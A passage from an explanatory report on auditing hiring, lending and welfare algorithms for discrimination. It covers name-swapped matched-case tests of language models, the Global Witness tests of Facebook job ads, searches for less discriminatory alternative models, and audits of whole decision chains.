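Tomar's published worst-group accuracy covered only groups with at least 25 people in the test data. On average, about 12 of the 18 possible combinations of race and sex met that minimum, so the figure left out about a third of the groups, and the model may have done worse on some of them.

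## Testing from outside with matched cases, including language models

An auditor who has no demographic records and does not trust the labels can still run a matched-case test. The auditor sends a model two applications that differ only in a signal of a protected attribute, such as the applicant's name, and compares the results. Both applications describe the same qualifications, so they should get the same decision, even if the auditor doesn't know which decision is right.

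Social scientists developed the method to study human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, which is an impact ratio of about 0.67. Kline, Rose and Walters published a larger version in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries, which found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring and little change over time.

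### Running the test

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this design to 14 large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. An auditor could follow much the same steps:

1. Choose the signals. Gao and colleagues took names from the lists in the earlier hiring experiments. It is best to use many names, because any single name may have associations unrelated to race.
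2. Build the files. Gao and colleagues used 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs in the US and made four pairs of applicants for each. Schools and past employers varied from pair to pair, but within a pair only the name differed.
3. Submit each file separately with the same instructions. Here the model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
4. Submit some files twice without changing anything, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. Gao and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the models' randomness to zero.
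5. Count the pairs in which the two decisions differ.

Write n for the number of pairs, b for the pairs in which only the white-named applicant gets a "yes", and c for those in which only the Black-named applicant does. Pairs with two identical answers cancel out, so

gap in callback rates = (b − c) ÷ n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443 out of 24,024 pairs, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. If race made no difference, b and c would be about equal. McNemar's test checks this by calculating

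(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The four pairs for each job are not independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole job postings, and their conclusions did not change.

The auditor should report the callback rates as well as the gap. A two-point gap gives an impact ratio of 0.75 if the model advances 8% of one group and 6% of the other, but 0.98 if it advances 80% and 78%. The test applications should also include borderline ones. If every applicant is clearly qualified, the model may advance both versions of an application even though it scores one of them lower.

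### What the test adds to group accuracy

The test needs no labels, so recruiters' biased verdicts cannot distort the comparison. Model 2, the hiring model with equal accuracy for both groups, had other figures that suggested it may apply a higher threshold to group B. If the model can distinguish the groups by name, the employer can check this by resubmitting the same applications with the names swapped. If the threshold is higher for group B, some applications would pass with a group A name and fail with a group B name. Accuracy by group cannot isolate a difference in thresholds because it compares different people with different records.

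### What the test misses

Passing the test does not show that real applicants fare equally, because real applicants differ in more than their names. Suppose a model penalises gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have raised children. Both versions of each test file have the same gap, so the model penalises both equally and the test does not detect the disadvantage to these women.

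An auditor can vary such proxies too, but has to think of each one first. Keita and colleagues list studies that found two effects a test varying only names would have missed. In these studies, disability-related awards lowered GPT-4's ranking of a résumé, and models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English.

Names suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a gap in results between names may partly reflect assumptions about class. One remedy is to choose names from each racial group that people associate with a similar social background.

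A model may also fail to infer the applicant's group from the signal. Keita and colleagues checked this by asking four models which group each applicant seemed to belong to. The models gave the intended group in at least 98.5% of answers for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions. The figure was 48% for the Native American versions and 8% for the white ones, mostly because the models answered that they could not tell. If a test finds no gap for Native American applicants, the reason may be that the model did not infer their group.

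Finally, the files may be unrealistic. Keita and colleagues started from a public collection of 2,484 résumés, all but one of which list employers as "Company Name". This stops an employer's reputation from affecting the result, but a real screening tool would receive employers' actual names, and their reputations might affect its output.

### The objection that race cannot change alone

Some legal scholars and philosophers object that matched tests cannot change race or sex while keeping everything else fixed. Race can affect where people grow up, which schools they attend and how employers treat them. Two identical résumés may therefore represent different achievements if one applicant overcame more obstacles. Treating the two alike might undervalue that applicant. The same objection applies to counterfactual fairness.

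The best reply is that a matched-case test only has to change what the reader of the file sees, not anyone's race, and measure whether the reader responds. The test therefore measures something close to what the law prohibits, which is treating someone worse because of race. The objection does succeed against the broader claim that the measured gap is the whole effect of race on a person's chances. Keita and colleagues avoid that claim. Their versions for different racial groups also list different affiliations and, for some groups, an extra language, so they do not attribute differences between those versions to race alone.

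### Testing language models

An employer can ask the same language model to screen applicants, suggest salaries and write recommendations. Many of these tasks have no correct answer, so the auditor cannot calculate accuracy. A matched-case test still works because it compares one output with another.

In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that rank résumés by how well their text matches a job description. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of cases and female-associated names in 11%. OpenAI's study of "first-person fairness", also from 2024, looked at the chatbot's users instead of job applicants, comparing ChatGPT's replies to the same request from users with different names. OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of the name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. That figure covers a broad mix of requests, so it is weak evidence about a specific task such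 as hiring.

Gao and colleagues' more recent results on race are in the opposite direction from Wilson and Caliskan's. Positive numbers in the table show by how many percentage points the model favoured white or male applicants.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
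| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of models tested, chance could explain Gemma's gender gap and both gaps for Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini. Of the 13 models released after 2023, seven significantly favoured Black applicants even after the correction, and none significantly favoured white applicants. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, 5.80 points in favour of women.

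Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well first led the models to favour Black or female applicants, and later brought them closer to equal treatment. That fits the results, but the study includes only one model from 2023. Favouring Black or female applicants is also unequal treatment, and US discrimination law protects white and male applicants too.

### Realistic prompts and other outputs

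A model that treats names equally in a short test may not do so in an employer's software. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, in which simple instructions not to discriminate stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context. Gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points and favoured Black and female applicants. That is about four times the largest race gap that Gao and colleagues found with their bare prompt. Keita and colleagues also cite an experiment in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 wordings of the request. An auditor should therefore test with the employer's actual instructions and job descriptions, and repeat the test when either changes.

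Results also depend on which output the auditor examines. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each résumé, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five mostly older models to act first as a regular recruiter and then as a senior expert. In each role, the models estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short rationale for each version. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary in both roles, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini's estimates as a regular recruiter were $899 higher on average for the male versions.

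The male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names, titles and pronouns, with words such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. To separate these effects, the researchers gave both versions of 300 résumés identical descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns then raised the salary in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Male-coded descriptions raised it in all four models in both roles. Much of the original gap therefore came from the descriptions, and an audit that changed only the name would have missed that part.

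These salary gaps favoured men, whereas most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' study favoured women for interviews. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and cues, but an employer that uses a model for both tasks should test it on each.

Comparing names only with each other can also hide an effect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a version of each résumé with no name. One model, labelled Gemini-fast, gave an underqualified applicant a lower score with a Black, white or other racially distinctive name than with no name. If the penalties had been equal, comparing the groups would have shown no difference.

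### Changes that cancel out

Changing an applicant's name can change many of a model's decisions without favouring either group overall. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave different decisions in 3,643 (15%) of Gao and colleagues' pairs. Its race gap was only 3.01 points, because about 2,180 of those differences favoured the Black applicant and about 1,460 favoured the white one. If the two numbers had been equal, the gap would have been zero, even though changing the name would still have changed 15% of the decisions.

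An auditor should report the total number of matched pairs whose outcomes differ (b + c) as well as the difference between the counts in each direction (b − c). To find out whether race is responsible, the auditor can also pair names from the same racial group. If outcomes differ just as often in those pairs, the model is probably reacting to individual names.

The same thing can happen when a model only summarises applications. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. When the name changed, the facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly, mostly in the extremes. When another language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, this variation made decisions less stable in both directions instead of consistently harming one group. A conventional audit that looks for an average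 gap might miss this.

### When equal answers are wrong

Matched-case tests usually count any difference in a model's answers as a fault, but sometimes the correct answer depends on the group. For example, a US clothing shop that bans headwear could forbid a job applicant to wear a baseball cap, but the law may require it to allow a hijab. A chatbot that treated the two alike would give bad legal advice. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

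They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups, and half call for treating them alike. They score models on two measures:

- Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the correct group.
- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct picks, divided by the same number plus the questions in the second 1,000 on which the model wrongly picks a group.

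A model that always answers "no difference" scores 0 for difference awareness. A model that picks the right group on the first 1,000 questions but also picks a group on all the others scores 1 for difference awareness and 0.5 for contextual awareness.

The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. Given such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might reply that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences lowered contextual awareness instead.

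Four of the eight sets concern facts, such as which of two countries had a higher percentage of Christians. The other four depend on values, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into certain occupations. People who oppose affirmative action would reject some of the answers scored as correct in these four sets. Wang and colleagues therefore advise users to choose the sets that fit their purpose and not to average across them.

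It makes sense for auditors to write down before the test whether the two answers to each prompt should match, and why. Decisions about equally qualified applicants should normally match. Answers to questions about religious accommodation may have to differ, and an auditor would need to check them against current law.

### Facebook's job advertisements

The campaign group Global Witness used a related method to test Facebook. It could not create matched users, so it took real vacancies from a job site, advertised them with gender-neutral wording and pictures, and paid Facebook to show them. After about a week, it checked who had seen the advertisements. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at one of the organisations that later filed complaints, described the test in Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026).

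In the first test, which Global Witness ran on Facebook in Britain in 2021, men made up 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95% of those who saw an advertisement for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw one for psychologists. If equal numbers of men and women used Facebook, a man was 24 times as likely as a woman to see the mechanic advertisement. Global Witness had not targeted the advertisements by sex, so the gaps came from Facebook's delivery system.

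These figures don't show whether Facebook was responding to differences in qualifications. To test this, researchers at the University of Southern California advertised real openings that required roughly the same skills, one at a company with mostly male staff and the other at a company with mostly female staff. The Intercept (2021) reported that Facebook still showed the first kind to more men and the second to more women.

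Facebook said in 2021 that it was considering changes in Europe, according to BusinessLIVE's *Facebook targets ads along gender lines, Global Witness asserts* (2021). It has since stopped advertisers in the EU from targeting job advertisements by age, sex or postcode, as it had already done in the US after lawsuits. But Global Witness had obtained its results without such targeting.

Later tests in France and the Netherlands led to the two 2025 decisions against Meta, Facebook's owner, described earlier. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that Global Witness's results created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it. An outside test was therefore enough to make Meta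 justify itself, although the testers had never seen the algorithm. But the Institute did not treat every gap as discrimination. It found no age discrimination, although Global Witness had also found that some age groups saw the advertisements more often.

In a ruling on 10 October 2025, the French regulator, the Défenseur des Droits, gave Meta three months to ensure that its system displayed job advertisements without discrimination. Meta replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. In the Dutch case, Meta had argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

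Napolitano reports that Meta, in its defence before the French regulator, compared its system to a sports brand that advertises in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. The comparison is weak because anyone can buy a sports magazine, whereas a woman on Facebook cannot choose to see the mechanic advertisements that the algorithm shows to men. She also cannot click on an advertisement she never sees, so the system gets little evidence that she might be interested.

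## Searching for an equally useful model with smaller disparities

An audit of a single model can measure its disparities but can't show whether the developer could have avoided them. Retraining the same kind of model on the same data often produces one that is about as accurate but selects different people. A plaintiff in a US disparate impact case can win by producing an equally useful model with smaller disparities, so employers and lenders have good reason to look for one first.

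### Many models, about the same accuracy

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, use the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of different models with equivalent performance, meaning that their performance on the same test data differs by no more than a small chosen amount. Multiplicity arises because the same number of errors can fall on different people. It also arises because training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the random seed fixes those choices, so changing the seed gives a slightly different model.

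Suppose the developer of the two hiring models trains three more. The employer again tests each model on 1,000 applicants per group, half of them qualified.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Selection rate, group A | Selection rate, group B | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 76% | 52% | 50% | 2 points | 0.96 |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 36% | 24 points | 0.60 |
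| 3 | 80% | 79% | 55% | 49% | 6 points | 0.89 |
| 4 | 76.5% | 76% | 55% | 54% | 1 point | 0.98 |
| 5 | 80.5% | 79% | 56% | 47% | 9 points | 0.84 |

Models 2 and 3 are equally accurate overall, but Model 3's gap is a quarter the size of Model 2's. Model 3 advances 60 more qualified people from group B than Model 2 does, and 20 fewer from group A.

Each of the two models is wrong about 400 of the 2,000 applicants. If they make no mistakes in common, they disagree about 800 people, and the result for each of those people depends on which model the employer happened to keep. If Model 2 rejects an applicant whom Model 3 would have advanced, the employer cannot justify the rejection on grounds of accuracy, because Model 3 is just as accurate.

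A smaller gap gives the employer a reason to prefer one model to another, but it does not remove this arbitrariness for individuals. One partial remedy is to run several equally good models on each application and have a person review the cases where their predictions differ.

### Running the search

A developer could search as follows:

1. Fix the business measure and the largest acceptable loss before training any candidates. Here the employer might require overall accuracy of at least 79%, one point below Model 2.
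2. Fix the disparity measure, such as the gap in selection rates.
3. Split the data into one part for training, one for choosing among candidates and one for a final check.
4. Train many candidates with different features, training weights, settings and random seeds, and try different thresholds, using the same threshold for everyone. The label can vary too. Black and colleagues mention models trained on US tax data, whose disparities shrank when they predicted how much money an audit would bring in instead of whether there was fraud.
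5. Plot usefulness against disparity and discard candidates that miss the business requirement.
6. Take the remaining candidate with the smallest disparity and measure it again on the data kept for the final check.
7. Record every candidate's results, the reason for rejecting it and the reason for ending the search.

The five hiring models give this plot:

```
Overall accuracy
81% |
    |        5
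80% |     3                 2
    |
79% | 1
    |
78% |
    |
77% |
    |4
76% |
    +----+----+----+----+----+
    0    5    10   15   20   25
    Gap in selection rates (points)
```

The best candidates are towards the upper left. Models 5, 3, 1 and 4 form a frontier, along which a smaller gap always means lower accuracy. Model 2 is far to the right of this frontier. If the employer required at least 79% accuracy, it would rule out Model 4 and choose Model 1.

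A developer who chose by worst-group accuracy would pick Model 2, which has the largest gap. Worst-group accuracy is another measure of usefulness, so it belongs on the vertical axis.

The choice of business measure can even rule out every alternative. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether an alternative exists, and requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups. Under that definition, none of the other four models is an alternative to Model 2, because all of them are less accurate for group B. Black and colleagues argue that companies should have to justify their definition of performance, since each extra requirement leaves fewer equivalent models. If errors cost the employer the same in either group, it would struggle to justify rejecting Model 3 because of its lower accuracy for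 group B.

### When to stop

The next candidate might always be better, so the developer needs a reason to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose stopping when the expected benefit of one more model is worth less than the cost of training it. The expected benefit is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement when it does. The improvement cannot exceed the smallest gap found so far, because a gap cannot fall below zero. After t models, with 95% confidence, the chance of beating the best is at most

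1 − ((t − 1) ÷ 0.05 + 1)^(−1 ÷ (t − 1))

For 60 models this is about 11%. If the smallest gap so far is two points, the next model can be expected to reduce it by at most 0.23 points on average. After 300 models the limit falls to 0.06 points. The developer can apply the formula after every model without weakening the guarantee, and can show the result to a court.

The guarantee applies only if the same random procedure produces every candidate model. It therefore does not cover a developer who tries new features after seeing earlier results, and it cannot be used to predict what a different procedure might find.

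Hays and colleagues trained about four million models on data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points across models of the same kind, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, the expected gain from training another was hundredths of a percentage point. Training cost about $0.00004 per model.

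These results probably overstate what a large lender could gain from retraining alone. Each search used samples of 3,000 people, whereas lenders may have records on hundreds of thousands or millions. More data usually makes retrained models more alike, and it increases the computation needed to train each one.

### How American lenders search

US lenders have worked under credit discrimination law for about 50 years and have used algorithms for most of that time. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders test their models. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending team. These institutions typically screened inputs for protected characteristics and close proxies, then tested the riskiest models for disparate impact.

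When they found a disparity, most lenders looked for an alternative model by "drop-one" analysis: removing one input, retraining the model, and repeating this for each input. With 30 inputs, this produces 30 candidates out of more than a billion possible combinations of inputs. Drop-one analysis can also miss a disparity that two similar inputs cause together, because removing either one leaves the other in place. A few lenders instead trained thousands of candidates and chose the fairest among those within 1–2% of the best performance.

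Many lenders also kept demographic data away from the people who built the models. One engineer said that when a model failed a disparity test, its modellers could not see the results, so they had to change it without knowing how. Another institution gave its modellers a tool that estimated disparities, but limited how often they could use it because repeated runs might indirectly reveal demographic information.

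Even when a team found a better model, business executives decided whether to use it. Some lenders mainly wanted a search they could show to a regulator. One lender often skipped statistical testing of conventional credit models because it was confident it could justify them.

The interviewees said regulators' examinations drove this work more than the threat of lawsuits did. That pressure has since weakened. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalized *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which removes disparate impact from the bureau's credit rules. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to the consumer law group NCLC. A legal briefing on Mondaq advises lenders to keep testing because they still face disparate impact claims under other laws. If the interviewees were right about what motivated their employers, some lenders will probably search less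 anyway.

The interviews took place before the rule changed and did not include small lenders or state regulators. Participants may also have described their own work favourably.

### What an auditor can infer from small models

An outside auditor or plaintiff usually lacks the data and computing power to train a rival to a large commercial model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the frontier from much smaller models, using what it calls a scaling law. If the disputed model lies far from the estimated frontier, a better one could probably be trained, even though nobody has done so yet.

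The auditor needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and the amount of data used to train it. The method has four steps:

1. Train small models with a penalty on the gap between groups, and vary the strength of the penalty.
2. Plot each model's loss against its gap. The lowest losses at each gap form the frontier for small models.
3. Fit a formula with seven constants to this frontier.
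4. Put the disputed model's size and amount of training data into the formula to predict the frontier for models of that scale.

In the formula, model size and data affect only one part, roughly

constant + a ÷ (model size)^b + a ÷ (amount of data)^c

A larger model or more data lowers the whole frontier without changing its shape, so small models can be informative about large ones.

Cen and colleagues say that seven small models could be enough because there are seven constants to fit, but that would leave no data to check the fit. Their experiments used far more models, with 100 penalty strengths and three runs of each. The predicted frontiers resembled the measured ones, although several sets of constants fitted about equally well. All the data were synthetic, and the experiments varied model size but not the amount of data.

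They also call the method conservative, since better models than those on the measured frontier almost certainly exist. That is true of the small models, but extrapolating to a large model can err in either direction, and the method gives no margin of error. Moreover, the formula concerns the gap in average scores, which an employer that advances everyone above a threshold could reduce without changing whom it selects.

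Cen and colleagues are unsure whether a court would accept proof that an alternative exists without seeing the alternative. They suggest the estimate could at least support a request for more data or access to the model. That seems the best use for it until someone tests the method on real records.

### Alternatives that exist only on paper

A developer may reply that its disparity is unavoidable because the groups have different base rates. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show when this is true. They measure usefulness as the true positive rate minus λ times the false positive rate, where λ sets the relative cost of false positives. If group A has the higher base rate, decisions with equal selection rates can be at least as useful as the developer's model whenever that model's usefulness is no more than

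1 − min(n_A ÷ n₊, λ × n_B ÷ n₋) × (p_A − p_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and p_A and p_B are the base rates.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with 500 qualified people in group A and 200 in group B. If λ is 1, usefulness is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Perfect decisions would select only the 700 qualified people. Selecting another 300 people from group B would equalise the selection rates but raise the false positive rate to 300 ÷ 1,300, or 23%. The highest usefulness possible with equal selection rates is therefore 0.77. A model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% has a usefulness of 0.70, so equally useful decisions with equal selection rates exist.

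This refutes the claim that the gap is mathematically necessary, but it does not supply a better model, because making those decisions requires knowing in advance who is qualified. Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory decision rule is computationally hard in general, even with complete information about the population. But with that information, an efficient method can come as close to the least discriminatory rule as the developer likes, so computational difficulty is a poor excuse for overlooking a large improvement.

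Laufer and colleagues define an alternative by how one can reasonably expect it to perform on new people, because good results on existing data are not enough. Suppose a plaintiff has the developer's old labelled test data and records of people who applied later. A rule that selects exactly the qualified people in the old data and everyone in the later records would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap in selection rates on the later records, but it would be useless for future applicants. Under this definition, a court might be sceptical of a complicated neural network that beats a simple model only on data its builder has already seen.

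To test how often improvements carry over to new data, they repeatedly drew up to 100 retrained models, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and measured its gap on another. On US census income data, the gap shrank by between 0.6 and 4.5 points, depending on the method. Random forests (ensembles of decision trees) also became slightly more useful, while logistic regression became less so. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the original gap was small, they found no statistically significant reduction.

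The chosen model often did not have the smallest gap on the new data. On the German records, it had the smallest gap among the candidates less than 2% of the time. A developer who searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing developers for this. Black and colleagues argue that a rejected model can be evidence against a company that knew the model would serve the same purpose with less disparity. The two positions are compatible if courts judge the company by what it knew when it chose the model, which dated test results can show.

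### How much accuracy to give up

Courts and regulators have not agreed on how closely an alternative must match the original model's performance. Some courts have asked for an "equally effective" alternative, while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". Courts have rejected alternatives with high costs but also held that some extra administrative expense does not justify discrimination.

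Modellers within lenders have the same dispute. *The Fair Lending Model* reports that some reject an alternative that scores 0.49, when the current model scores 0.50, on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. One interviewee pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. A lender that tolerates this much decline for convenience has a weak argument against accepting a smaller decline to reduce a disparity.

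Upstart, a lending technology company, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants, then searched for alternatives by trying every combination of the model's inputs and adjusting its settings. It accepted those whose performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original model's, and found several with smaller disparities. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models", and the two sides never agreed on a standard. The search took almost two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

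One advantage of the monitor's standard is that the company has already accepted that much uncertainty about its own model. But the standard becomes more lenient as the test gets smaller. With 2,000 test applicants, a model with 80% accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, which would admit Models 1, 3 and 5 as alternatives to Model 2. With only 200 applicants, the margin is 5.5 points, and Model 4 would also pass. It is better to set the tolerance by what errors cost, then test on enough people to measure differences of that size. Replacing Model 2 with Model 1 means 20 more errors in 2,000 decisions, and the employer can estimate what those errors would cost.

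### Whether the search is itself discrimination

Many lenders fear that using protected attributes while building a model counts as treating people differently by race or sex, even if the finished model never receives them. Some therefore avoid newer methods, even though most interviewees who discussed them thought they would work better than drop-one analysis.

Black and colleagues argue that developers may lawfully choose among finished models based on their effects on groups. They reason that the developer applies the chosen model to everyone in the same way and makes no decision about an individual because of race. They distinguish this from the college admissions policies that the Supreme Court struck down in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), under which an applicant's race could determine admission. That case also applied the Constitution's equal protection clause, which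 does not directly bind private companies.

The strongest objection to choosing Model 3 over Model 2 for its racial effects is that the developer knows some applicants from group A will lose a place as a result. But those applicants were not entitled to have Model 2 used, and its results may depend partly on a random seed. This reply is persuasive when the models are equally useful. It is weaker if the developer gives up accuracy to reach a chosen racial balance, because the employer then has no ordinary business reason for the choice.

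The legal risk also depends on how the search uses the protected attribute. The most cautious approach is to measure disparities only after training. One lender's lawyers approved an automated search that used disparity to guide the choice of features and settings, because the model itself did not use the attribute. Black and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. A developer can try the more cautious methods first and turn to the others only if the remaining disparity justifies the legal risk.

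## Auditing the whole decision process in use

Even the best model a developer can find is only one step in a decision. Other people and other software handle each case before and after the model scores it, and they can treat groups differently although the model passed its tests. In the hiring example, an auditor could follow an application through five points:

1. Data entry. Some records arrive late or incomplete. If the software treats an unverified degree as no degree, applicants with foreign degrees may score lower than they did in the tests, where the records were complete.
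2. Other tools. A program that reads résumés or filters applicants may remove people before the model scores them.
3. The cut-off. The developer may have tested the model at 0.5, but a recruiter with too many applicants may raise the threshold to 0.7, where the groups' selection rates could be quite different.
4. Staff review. Recruiters may accept the model's advice for one group and question it for another.
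5. Appeals. A second look helps only people who know they can ask for one and are willing to.

At each point, the auditor counts how many members of each group go in and how many come out. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) did this for Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use a commercial platform to search for candidates and then draw up shortlists for employers. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

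Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, staff shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men, an impact ratio of 0.76. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the ratio was 0.79.

The audit could not trace these gaps to a particular step. Staff kept no record of their search terms or their reasons for shortlisting. The platform let them filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody logged when they did, and the vendor did not disclose how it matched or ranked people. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications, so differences in qualifications may explain part of the gaps.

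The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed their records. Either way, worst-group accuracy cannot reveal a problem with this group, because it is calculated only for groups in the data.

### When staff override the model

Suppose a model advances 400 of 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and recruiters then review every case.

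| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model advances | 400 | 400 |
| Recruiters reject against its advice | 40 | 100 |
| Recruiters advance against its advice | 60 | 18 |
| Advanced in the end | 420 | 318 |

The model's impact ratio is 1.0, but the ratio for the final decisions is 0.76. The recruiters overrode the model about equally often in the two groups, 100 times in group A and 118 in group B, but the overrides mostly helped applicants in group A and mostly hurt those in group B. An auditor who counted overrides without checking their direction would find little wrong.

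Appeals could widen the gap. If 10% of rejected applicants in group A appeal, compared with 5% in group B, and half of all appeals succeed, the ratio falls to 0.75.

Some overrides may be right, because recruiters may have information the model lacks. To check, the auditor can compare override rates among applicants with similar scores and records. A second recruiter can then judge a sample of the overridden cases without seeing the model's advice or the applicant's group. The auditor can also run a matched-case test on recruiters by giving them the same file and the same advice under different names.

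Research suggests that judges often override algorithmic recommendations, and that these overrides sometimes vary with the defendant's group. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also cites a 2024 sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from the algorithm's advice. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences, though this correlation could partly reflect case facts missing from the data.

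Human review can also narrow gaps. In a child protection experiment reported in *Better Together?* (2025), staff who used an algorithm produced smaller disparities in investigations by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than the algorithm would have produced alone. The figures for the algorithm alone are simulated, because it never made the decisions without staff. An auditor therefore can't assume that human review makes a process fairer or less fair, and has to measure decisions before and after review.

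### Several vendors in one chain

An employer may buy its résumé reader from one company and its ranking model from another, then set the cut-off itself. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) describe an example in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, a review of research and regulation on such supply chains. The résumé reader ignores protected attributes, the ranking model is built for demographic parity, and the cut-off is chosen to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Each part meets its own standard, but the combined system may meet none of the three.

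Tools that each pass the four-fifths test can also fail it when used in sequence. Suppose the résumé reader correctly processes every application from group A but only 85% of those from group B, and the ranking model then advances 40% of the remaining A applicants and 34% of the remaining B applicants. Each tool has an impact ratio of 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold. But together they advance 40% of group A and 28.9% of group B, a ratio of 0.72. The ranking model's vendor would not see the résumé reader's failures, because those applicants never reach its product.

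Responsibility is divided in the same way. The employer is usually liable for discrimination but cannot inspect or change the vendor's model. The vendor, which can change the model, may know little about how each customer uses it. New York City's hiring law requires the employer to obtain the audit, but a vendor can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets.

Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend testing the components separately and together, and requiring each vendor to disclose which fairness measure it used. Contracts should state who fixes which kind of fault, how quickly and at whose expense. Their study is a review, not an experiment, so it does not show how often a chain of components discriminates when each component passes its own fairness test.

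They also argue that nobody in the chain can see enough to audit all of it, even if everyone cooperates. That seems too pessimistic about measuring gaps between groups, since an employer that knows its applicants' groups can compare those who applied with those it hired without any vendor's help. Finding the cause of a gap is much harder, and the employer does need the vendors to do that.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

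Amsterdam tested a welfare model more thoroughly than most public bodies do, and the results changed when the model went live. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw jointly reported on the project in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

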